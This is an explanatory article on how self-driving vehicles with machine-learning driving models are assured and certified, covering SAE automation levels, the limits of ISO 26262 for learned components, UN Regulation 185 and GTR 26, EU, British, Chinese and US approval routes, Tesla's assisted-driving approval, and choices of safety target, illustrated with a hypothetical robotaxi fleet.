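# Safety Assurance and Certification of Self-Driving Vehicles and Robots that Use Machine Learning

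## What has to be approved, and why learned driving is hard to certify

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do all the driving, with no person supervising. Part of that software, and in some designs nearly all of it, is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Many robots now use learned components too. Before such a machine goes into service, its maker has to gather evidence and argue that it is acceptably safe for a stated use, which engineers call assurance. Certification is a narrower, formal declaration that the system meets a particular set of requirements, so its value depends on how good those requirements are.

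Who makes the declaration depends on the country. Under type approval, an authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before the maker sells any. The European Union uses type approval, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, sets out what the authorities must assess in an automated vehicle. UN Regulation No. 185, which also uses type approval, should take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The United States uses self-certification. The maker declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issues no approvals, as NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* explains. NHTSA can still buy a car from a dealer,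 test it and penalise the maker if it fails.

### The driving task and the levels of automation

The vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association SAE International and usually cited by its SAE number, J3016. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, meaning everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights and horn. It excludes choosing the destination and the time of the trip. The EU regulation adds time scales, with milliseconds for braking for a sudden hazard and seconds for choosing a lane or judging a gap.

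An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform this whole task on a sustained basis. It does so within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions the maker designed it for. J3016 sorts driving features into six levels by what the person and the system each have to do.

| Level | SAE name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who responds when it cannot go on |
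|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person, with help on both | The person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | The person, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within its ODD | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, without ODD limits | The system |

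For approval, the important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. Features below it are driver assistance, and the term ADS applies only to those above it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the SAE terms, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels. It depends on the role the designers gave the person, regardless of what the person does, so someone who stares at a phone with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only momentarily and does not drive the car.

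A second distinction is between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system that has a problem prompts the person to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds while they do. A level 4 system has to bring itself to what the legal and SAE texts call a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. ISO/SAE give the example of a driverless car that has a failure in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance. A system that can do this only where there is a free shoulder is still level 3. A level 4 system has nobody at the wheel, so its maker can't rely on an attentive driver in the safety argument, as the maker of a level 2 feature can.

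A hypothetical robotaxi service operates at level 4 in one city, at up to 60 km/h, with a single trained model steering each car. Its 500 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, which makes 25 million miles for the fleet, or about 68,000 a day. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 real robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, spread over more than two dozen cities. That is an average of at most 333 per city, so the hypothetical fleet is large for one city but plausible. All 500 cars run the same model, so any mistake in it is present in every car and can appear whenever one of them meets the situation that triggers it.

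### Modular and end-to-end designs

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a pipeline of separate modules. First, perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist 12 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second. Prediction uses that description to estimate where each road user may go over the next few seconds. Planning combines those forecasts with the map and the route to produce a trajectory, a series of positions with times attached. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some of these modules, especially perception, may be learned, but they pass each other messages in an agreed format, which an engineer can log and compare with what was really on the road.

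The messages are also the weak point. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls these interfaces brittle. Developers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the planner works from a delayed and simplified description of the scene. If the message format has no field for a pedestrian's glance at traffic, the planner never receives that information, even if the camera recorded it clearly.

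An end-to-end model is a single trained system, without hand-designed interfaces between modules, that maps sensor data, the car's speed, map data and route commands to a driving path or to steering and throttle. An early example, PilotNet (2016), was trained on human driving to turn front-camera images directly into a steering command. Engineers do not choose the meaning of the numbers that pass between the layers of such a network. During training, the error in the final output propagates back through the network, and the early layers adjust to reduce it.

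The term "end-to-end" has since come to cover a wider range of systems. Guan and colleagues point out that many current systems still compute structures that a person can recognise, such as a bird's-eye grid of occupied space or a set of tokens for objects and lanes. Vision-language-action models, which build on a language model, can also produce text about the drive. All of these systems count as end-to-end because their developers train the parts together to improve the final plan. An assessor who knows only that a robotaxi is end-to-end therefore knows rather little about what can be inspected. The form of the output is more informative, because ordinary code can check a planned trajectory against the road edge and nearby obstacles before the car follows it, whereas a bare steering command is much harder to check.

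Guan and colleagues note that a jointly trained model can be harder to debug than a modular system when it fails, and even when it performs well, it may be unclear which internal part is responsible. The model may also have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the car's own motion or the route signal and making too little use of the images. In models that imitate human drivers, errors can also compound, because a small deviation can take the car into situations that are rare in the training data, where another error is more likely.

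### How conventional functional safety works

The baseline for ordinary vehicle electronics is ISO 26262, a series of functional safety standards whose second edition dates from 2018. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the process. Engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. They rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard and refine it into functional, technical and finally software and hardware requirements.

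Adaptive cruise control with hand-written code is an example of this chain. The hazard is that the car follows too closely because a distance sensor has failed. The safety goal is that the car must never close the gap to the vehicle ahead based on missing or outdated distance data. Several steps down, a software requirement might be to reject any distance reading older than 100 milliseconds (an invented figure). A programmer writes the function, a colleague checks the code against the requirement, and a test checks whether the function rejects a reading 150 milliseconds old. An assessor can start from that test and trace each step back to the hazard. This trail is called traceability, and it forms much of the safety case, the maker's structured argument for safety.

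The test in this example is verification, a check that a piece of work meets its specification. Validation checks that the finished product is safe in actual use. If test drives in dense traffic showed that 100 milliseconds was too long, the vehicle would fail validation even though its code had passed verification.

ISO 26262 assumes that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and it sets no permitted error rate for software. The required rigour rises with the ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage. For error handling, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C and adds an independent parallel channel at ASIL D.

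All of this concerns malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, a part of the third edition that was still a working draft in June 2026, states that it "does not address the nominal performance" of the electronics. Suppose low sun dazzles the robotaxi's cameras and the model keeps steering towards a pedestrian. All the hardware works and the code runs as written, so it is hard to identify a malfunction. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", and ISO/PAS 8800 complements both standards for AI components, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains.

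### Where the method fails for a learned part

Every step from hazard to test needs a complete specification, but for a learned component engineers can write one only for the early steps. They can trace the requirement "avoid pedestrians" to a hazard, but nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" precise enough to check software against. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argues that human categories of this kind are hard to define completely by rules and need examples as well, which is why developers turn to machine learning. A partial rule, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, can filter out some false detections, but it cannot distinguish a person in a wheelchair from a shopping trolley.

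Training data cannot replace the missing specification, because it covers only the cases it contains, while a specification covers all inputs of a kind, including those nobody has recorded. Dangerous cases are often rare, so even a representative data set may contain few of them. Successful training shows only that the model fits its examples, as far as the model and the learning method allow, so it does not amount to verification. Developers can estimate the error rate on data not used in training, but that estimate is statistical, and it can become outdated as the city's streets, vehicles and habits change after the data is collected.

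Code review fails too. A reviewer can read the cruise control function and spot a wrong comparison sign. A neural network offers millions of numerical weights or more, and no one of them corresponds to a rule about pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure what these two gaps cost. They took the standard's verification and testing methods, gave double weight to the highly recommended ones, and worked out what share stayed usable, averaged over the four ASILs:

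| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

They gave no score for a component that lacks both prerequisites, as a neural network that recognises pedestrians usually does. A method ruled out by one missing prerequisite is still ruled out when the second is missing too, so the shares of methods still usable for such a component can be at most 26% and 52%. These percentages don't measure safety, because a usable method may catch many faults or hardly any.

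The 2017 analysis covered the 34 techniques that the standard's first edition prescribed for single software units. About 40% did not apply to learned components. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. Others, such as tests at the boundary values of the inputs, carried over unchanged because they don't depend on how the unit works internally. But Salay and colleagues had assumed the easier case, in which learning stays inside separate units and conventional code connects them. They argued that an end-to-end model no longer has units in the usual sense. Researchers may find parts of the network with recognisable functions, but those parts emerged in training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. They advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use.

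Many developers have since done the opposite, and the standard has not yet been revised to match. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still argues for new requirements by citing the gaps that Salay and Czarnecki found. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety certifier UL expected the third edition to adapt the software part to machine learning and to be published in 2027. The 2017 objection is weaker where a model exposes a trajectory or an occupancy grid that other software can check, but it is just as strong for what happens inside the model.

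This problem would affect the robotaxi's maker most when it retrains the model. Suppose the cars brake late for cyclists in the rain. If the software were hand-written, an engineer would change a few lines, a reviewer would read the changes, and most of the earlier evidence would still apply. With a learned model, the maker adds several thousand recordings of cyclists in the rain and trains again. The new model may handle cyclists better, but any of its weights may have changed, which could unintentionally alter how all 500 cars behave at pedestrian crossings.

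## Finding which vehicle rules apply and what they require

The city's location determines how much of its evidence the robotaxi's maker has to show, to whom, and when. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that weak evidence tends to cause trouble before sale under type approval, in the test records and the approval file, but after sale under self-certification, in the reports of possible defects that makers must send to the regulator.

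### The two UN texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body usually called WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. There are two parallel texts because WP.29's members work under two treaties. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains how the treaties differ. The 1958 agreement covers countries that use type approval, among them the EU members, Japan and South Korea. If one of them approves a vehicle under a UN Regulation, the maker can sell it in the others without a second approval. The text for this agreement is UN Regulation No. 185. The 1998 agreement, which produces Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), also includes the United States, Canada and China, which have not joined the 1958 agreement. Its counterpart to Regulation 185 is GTR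 No. 26.

Regulation 185 is not yet law. The UN (2026) sent its formal notice to the parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation on that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected entry into force of "roughly one month" after the vote, which cannot be right for this regulation.

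The vote was enough to adopt GTR 26, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start that process, and a party that decides it cannot adopt the text must give WP.29 its reasons in writing.

Both texts cover levels 3 to 5. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, so it covers the robotaxi. WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still make sense for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

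### What the maker must show under the UN rules

The process starts with the company, which must run a safety management system, the audited processes by which it handles safety from design to retirement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft that preceded the vote, lists periodic audits by independent people inside and outside the company. Sandhu and colleagues add that the duties extend to suppliers and software developers. For the robotaxi, an auditor might ask how the company selects recordings for training, who may release a retrained model, and how a passenger's complaint about late braking reaches an engineer. Nobody can review the model's weights the way they would review code, so the authority has to rely more on the quality of these processes than it would for hand-written software.

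Next, the safety case must show that the particular system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human driver. It must also describe the operational design domain, which covers geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the car will meet. For the robotaxi, this means a city boundary, a limit of 60 km/h, and a stated amount of rain beyond which the cars stop taking passengers. If the description is vague, no one can tell whether the tests covered the conditions in which the cars will drive.

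The supporting evidence has to come from simulation, closed-track tests and public-road tests. Gardner (2026), a British lawyer, notes that no single method is enough. The maker also has to show that its simulator is credible. For example, if the simulator predicts that the robotaxi stops within 20 metres on a wet road (an invented figure), the maker needs track measurements to support the prediction.

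The authority then assesses the file. According to Sidley, it judges whether the test environments were suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests to confirm the maker's claims. These tests sample the maker's evidence and do not replace it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, reproduces a March report in which Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass-fail criteria.

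After approval, the maker must monitor how the cars perform, report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the design domain, cybersecurity incidents and emergency manoeuvres among the reportable events. The vehicles must also support remote termination, which disables the driving system until an authorised person restores it. This is important for a fleet whose 500 cars share one model, because a fault in the model could affect all of them.

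The performance requirements are qualitative. For example, the draft provided that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley points out that it set no objective, quantitative thresholds and mandated no particular technology. This lets the same text cover shuttle buses and robotaxis, whether their driving systems are modular or end-to-end. But two competent authorities could also disagree about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement, approval by the more lenient one could open the market in the other's country. At a January meeting of the drafting group's parent body, Switzerland asked whether an authority that receives another's approval would also have certain powers of the approval authority. The British delegate answered that only the authority that grants the approval would have them.

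The UN's main remedy is shared guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, and a later version reached WP.29's November session. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a new series of workshops where authorities and industry can compare how they apply the rules. The first was held on 15 October. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, is similarly cautious and calls the rules a beginning rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

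### How the UN rules treat an end-to-end model

The UN texts assume that the software does not keep learning in the car, and Sandhu and colleagues read this as a prohibition. A robotaxi may record what it encounters, but its driving model must stay fixed until the maker releases a new one. A UN document on AI in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version of the system. The maker must validate and verify it again, have it reassessed, and release it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

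So when the maker retrains the robotaxi's model to handle cyclists in the rain, it can't present the result as a small repair. It is less clear how much of the old evidence the maker may reuse, because the retraining may have changed other behaviour too.

Japan raised the wider problem of end-to-end systems in an October 2026 proposal to the drafting group. It acknowledged that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive high-definition maps, but said that how they make decisions is only partly visible, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan proposed to identify the issues first, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

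That will take time, because the drafting group's mandate, as GlobalAutoRegs records it, provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. If a maker applies in 2027, the authority will therefore probably assess its end-to-end robotaxi under general rules. The authority can still ask hard questions about the model, but the regulation doesn't list them.

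### The European Union and its AI Act

In the EU, the maker applies to the approval authority of one member state, and an EU type approval from that authority is valid in all 27. The rules specific to cars that need no driver are in Regulation 2022/1426. The European Commission has since amended it, so applicants have to work from the current consolidated text, dated 24 March 2026.

The European Commission's regulation describes the driving task in more detail than the UN texts do. Its annexes set separate performance requirements for critical traffic scenarios, for the boundaries of the design domain and for failures, along with requirements on cybersecurity and data. Another annex covers compliance assessment, which starts with an analysis of the design domain, derives the behaviours the car needs there, and sorts the scenarios into nominal, critical and failure cases. For the robotaxi,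 a nominal case might be a left turn across a cycle lane, a critical one a child running out between parked cars, and a failure case the loss of a camera during the turn.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected that a draft of the EU's rules for automated driving required anticipatory driving without providing a way to verify it. It also questioned how one country's authority would assess compliance with another country's traffic rules. That question would affect the robotaxi only once its maker used the same approval to expand abroad. ETSC argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and makers should show that they meet it.

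Regulation 185 will add a second route or replace the first, depending on how the EU adopts it. The EU can adopt UN regulations either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission, 2025). Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to require vehicles at level 3 and above to comply with Regulation 185 before they can be sold.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) mostly leaves vehicles to vehicle law, even when a neural network drives them. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These systems can include safety components of regulated products. However, Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems from most of the Act if they are in products covered by certain older sector laws, including the EU's vehicle type-approval and general vehicle safety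 regulations. Legislators wanted to avoid a second approval system alongside the existing one.

The Act instead changes the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws for AI safety components. The robotaxi's maker therefore needs no separate AI Act assessment for its driving model. The Act's training-data requirements would affect that model only if the Commission wrote similar ones into a text such as Regulation 2022/1426. The exclusion would not cover a chatbot that answers passengers' questions and has no safety function. The Act would apply to it directly, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

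### Britain

Britain decides whether a vehicle may count as self-driving separately from its technical approval. The idea comes from a joint review by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales. Under their proposal, an authority would first approve the vehicle technically, then use a safety case, data and an equality impact assessment to decide whether to authorise it for self-driving. For the robotaxi, the equality assessment could include whether the model detects wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot.

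The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 turned the proposal into law. It makes a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, answerable for how the vehicle drives. It also provides for licences to operate vehicles without a responsible person on board, and for permits to run automated passenger services. The permits matter to robotaxi companies because the older taxi and bus laws were written for vehicles with a driver.

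Much of the Act can take effect only through further rules. In July 2026 Gardner listed secondary legislation and guidance on type approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring as still to come. Britain helped to draft the UN rules, and Gardner expects them to inform the technical approval. An approval under Regulation 185 could then cover much of the first stage, but it would not give the robotaxi British authorisation or a licence to carry passengers.

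### China

China also requires approval before sale, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology grants for each vehicle model. City governments license robotaxi services. On 30 July 2026, the government published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, which covers cars, buses and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to existing types from 1 July 2028.

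China is not a party to the 1958 agreement, so it does not have to accept approvals under Regulation 185. Its national rule still overlaps with the regulation. China's representative said at a UN session in January 2026 that the rule builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The rules on stopping are an example of that detail. When a level 4 system cannot go on, it must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition, the stable, stopped state described earlier. Under the Chinese standard, the car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is, with its hazard lights on. A level 3 system must be able to change lanes on the way to its stop, and the person may still take over during the manoeuvre. The robotaxi's maker could test such rules fairly directly. On a test track, an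 assessor could disable one of the car's cameras and check whether the car stops where the standard requires.

### The United States

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) notes that these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. A robotaxi built on an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet them without any evidence that its machine-learning model drives well.

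A robotaxi without those controls may need an exemption, but Ahsan and colleagues describe the available exemptions as too limited for large-scale commercial service. NHTSA has proposed changing two standards to fit automated vehicles, No. 102 on transmission controls and No. 135 on car brakes. Both changes were still proposals in July 2026.

Federal regulators act mainly after the cars are on the road, through mandatory crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. GTR 26 has not changed this, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules. One reason is that federal law requires a safety standard to be specific and objective, whereas a safety case is an argument that an assessor has to judge. NHTSA could write a standard that sets a braking distance much more easily than one that requires "no unreasonable risk".

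That obstacle does not apply to voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket on new guidance for automated driving, with comments due by 31 July 2027. The guidance's proposed chapters include safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance, testing methods, and monitoring after deployment. The list closely resembles the UN sequence, but a maker could ignore the finished guidance without breaking the law.

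In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Ahsan and colleagues list a requirement to submit safety cases among the federal options under discussion. They also cite a 2025 survey in which more than 93% of the industry's chief executives named a federal framework as the most consequential step towards safe deployment.

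Until then, the states decide whether the robotaxi may operate. Ahsan and colleagues compared ten jurisdictions as they stood in January 2026 and found large differences:

- In Georgia and North Carolina, the company needs little more than registration, insurance and compliance with existing law.
- Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification through an official channel, and reports after deployment.
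- Texas has required a state authorisation since September 2025, with fairly brief conditions such as a recording device. It defines no design domain of its own and bars cities from regulating driverless vehicles.
- California requires permits from two agencies, one for the vehicle and technology and one for the passenger service. Its programme moves in phases from testing with a safety driver to driverless service, and it ties authorisation to the certified design domain.
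- The District of Columbia required a human safety driver, so the robotaxi could not have operated there as designed.

In California, the hypothetical company would face something close to a pre-market review of its service, even though the vehicle itself needs no federal approval. In Georgia, it could start running the same 500 cars without anyone outside the company having read its safety case, or without having written one. The cars would be no more dangerous in Georgia, because the model is the same, but any weakness in the safety evidence might first show up in incidents with other road users.

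### Tesla's supervised system

A maker can also put an end-to-end model on the road as driver assistance. Tesla has done so with the system it sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, until recently called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It steers, brakes and changes lanes in ordinary traffic, but the person in the seat is legally the driver. Under UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, the driver remains responsible for the vehicle at all times and must permanently monitor both the road and the system. Approval therefore depends on the model and the driver together.

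EU law has an exemption route for new technology that does not fit existing requirements. The applicant has to explain the conflict with those requirements and present test results showing at least equivalent safety. According to European Commission guidelines, a national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own territory, which other member states may accept while the Commission decides. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's assisted-driving system a provisional approval in April 2026. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries followed with approvals of their own.

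EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted driving system needs the support of the member states in a technical committee, which has discussed it twice without a vote. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the next meeting had moved to 15 December, and the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. Approval requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, counted 12 states in favour after Italy's endorsement in November. On 4 December, Emirates 24|7's *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported that France would vote in favour, which would add one state and about 15% of the EU's population. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the Commission wants safety-relevant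 changes to the system before any EU-wide approval.

In November 2025, Tesla's European branch wrote that some of the rules were outdated and that changing its system to comply would make it unsafe and in many cases unusable. This is plausible for a driving system that uses machine learning, because a rule that dictates when a manoeuvre may begin can conflict with behaviour the model learned as a whole. But Tesla has a commercial interest in the claim, and its argument holds only if it can show that the exempted behaviour is at least as safe. RDW accepted that Tesla had shown this when it granted the exemption, and the Netherlands' request is for the other states to accept the same finding.

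ETSC objects to both the approval process and Tesla's system. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it warned that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national approval. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, includes a picture labelled as the system exceeding a speed limit, though one picture cannot show how often that happens.

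The complaint about a single approval applies to some degree to all European type approval, because one authority's decision counts everywhere. It is stronger against exemptions. Other states normally know which agreed requirements a vehicle met, but with an exemption they have to trust one authority's judgement that something else was just as safe. ETSC's worry about hands-off driving concerns the weakest part of the safety argument, because the driver is supposed to catch the model's mistakes and a person with little to do may be slow to notice one.

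If the committee and the Commission refuse the approval, the Dutch one lapses six months later. If they grant it, the robotaxi's maker gains less than it might hope, because the decision would show only that European authorities can approve an end-to-end model with an attentive person behind the wheel. To remove that person, a company would need approval under Regulation 2022/1426 or Regulation 185, with a safety case that accounts for every mistake a human driver would have caught.

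The table compares the routes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Route | Who decides | When | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority of a country that applies it | Before sale | Audited safety management system, safety case, three kinds of test | Expected in force in late January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority of one member state | Before sale | Performance requirements and scenario-based assessment | In force, consolidated text of 24 March 2026 |
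| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government, in separate approval and authorisation decisions | Before use as a self-driving vehicle | Technical approval, then a case for safe self-driving | Secondary legislation still to come in July 2026 |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Industry ministry for the vehicle, cities for the service | Before sale | Compliance with the mandatory standard | New types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
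| United States, federal | The maker, whom NHTSA can challenge | Declaration before sale, scrutiny afterwards | Compliance with general vehicle standards | Guidance docket open until 31 July 2027 |
| California | Two state agencies | Before each phase of operation | Permit applications tied to the design domain | In force |
| EU driver assistance, Regulation 171 with exemption | One national authority, then the member states and the Commission | Before sale | Equivalent safety, with a driver who monitors | Vote on Tesla's system possible on 15 December 2026 |

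## Setting the safety target and building the safety case

The robotaxi's maker has to decide how safe is safe enough before it can argue that its cars reach that level. The UN rules combine two targets, freedom from unreasonable risk and driving at least as well as a competent and careful human. In public, companies often use a third target, which is to cause less harm than the average human driver. A car can meet one of these targets and miss another.

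### Free from unreasonable risk

This target comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. As Koopman and Widen explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts".

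That definition sets no numerical limit on risk, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to add up the risks of separate hazards. A car could therefore meet the standard's requirements for each of 200 small hazards and still be dangerous overall.

To measure the target, a maker needs acceptance criteria, which are thresholds it sets in advance. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates global criteria from criteria for particular scenarios. For the robotaxi, a global criterion might limit injuries per million miles across the whole service, and a scenario-based one might limit collisions with pedestrians at crossings. The robotaxi company Waymo divides its criteria further. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by the severity of the potential harm and the car's role in the conflict, among other dimensions. Waymo (2025)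 lists twelve criteria for deciding whether its system is ready, and acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build a safety case.

The target can also miss the risk from generally poor driving. Regulators usually identify an unreasonable risk by tracing crashes to a particular fault that a recall can fix. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old, with poor judgement but no single fault to repair. If such cars replaced most human drivers, the roads could become more dangerous without giving anyone grounds for a recall.

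### As good as a competent and careful driver

The UN's other target is a competent and careful driver, which a maker has to turn into something measurable. Draft guidance from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, is meant to help with this. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that on 31 May 2026 Britain proposed wording that would let makers use reference-driver or behaviour-based approaches. A fuller version, also from UNECE, would let makers combine approaches and does not presume that any of them is better. Each maker would have to explain how it defined a competent and careful driver and how it allowed for national differences. The guidance may be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

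A reference-driver approach compares the car with a model of a human driver, or with data from human drivers, in the same situation. A behaviour-based approach sets out how a competent and careful driver behaves and checks whether the car does the same.

The choice can change whether a vehicle passes. Suppose a child appears from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. Using invented values, a reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop, and hits the child at about 32 km/h. A robotaxi that hit the child at 25 km/h would do better than that driver. But a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h before passing the van, and could have stopped in about 14 metres. The robotaxi would fail a behaviour-based test that required slowing beside parked vans.

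Koopman makes a similar objection to Waymo's reference model, which models a driver's response only after the conflict has become visible. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that existing reference models follow fixed rules and handle encounters with only one to three other road users, far fewer than a robotaxi may meet at a busy crossing. The paper proposes a reference driver that learns from large amounts of human driving data. It could handle more complicated scenes, but it would also be a learned model, and someone would have to verify it.

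### Less harm than the average driver

Engineers call the average-driver target positive risk balance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that it typically means a lower death rate than comparable human-driven cars have. The rate is simply the number of harms divided by the miles driven, but it is hard to decide which human-driven cars are comparable.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets at up to 60 km/h therefore needs a human baseline from similar streets. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the EU regulation ties its human baseline to the design domain in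 this way, while UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, does not. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out that public crash reports lack the miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

The average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. A new robotaxi could beat it because it has automatic emergency braking, even if its driving model were less safe than a human driver in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Comparing the robotaxi with human-driven cars that have the same equipment would reveal the subsidy.

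The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on a safety standard for self-driving vehicles in Britain. The options included the standard of an average human driver, a competent and careful driver, and a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Some respondents considered all of these standards too low.

### What an average can hide

Even a well-chosen baseline can conceal who gets hurt. The table shows invented death rates per 100 million miles.

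| | Human drivers | Robotaxi | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 0.90 | 0.45 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 0.20 | 0.40 | +100% |
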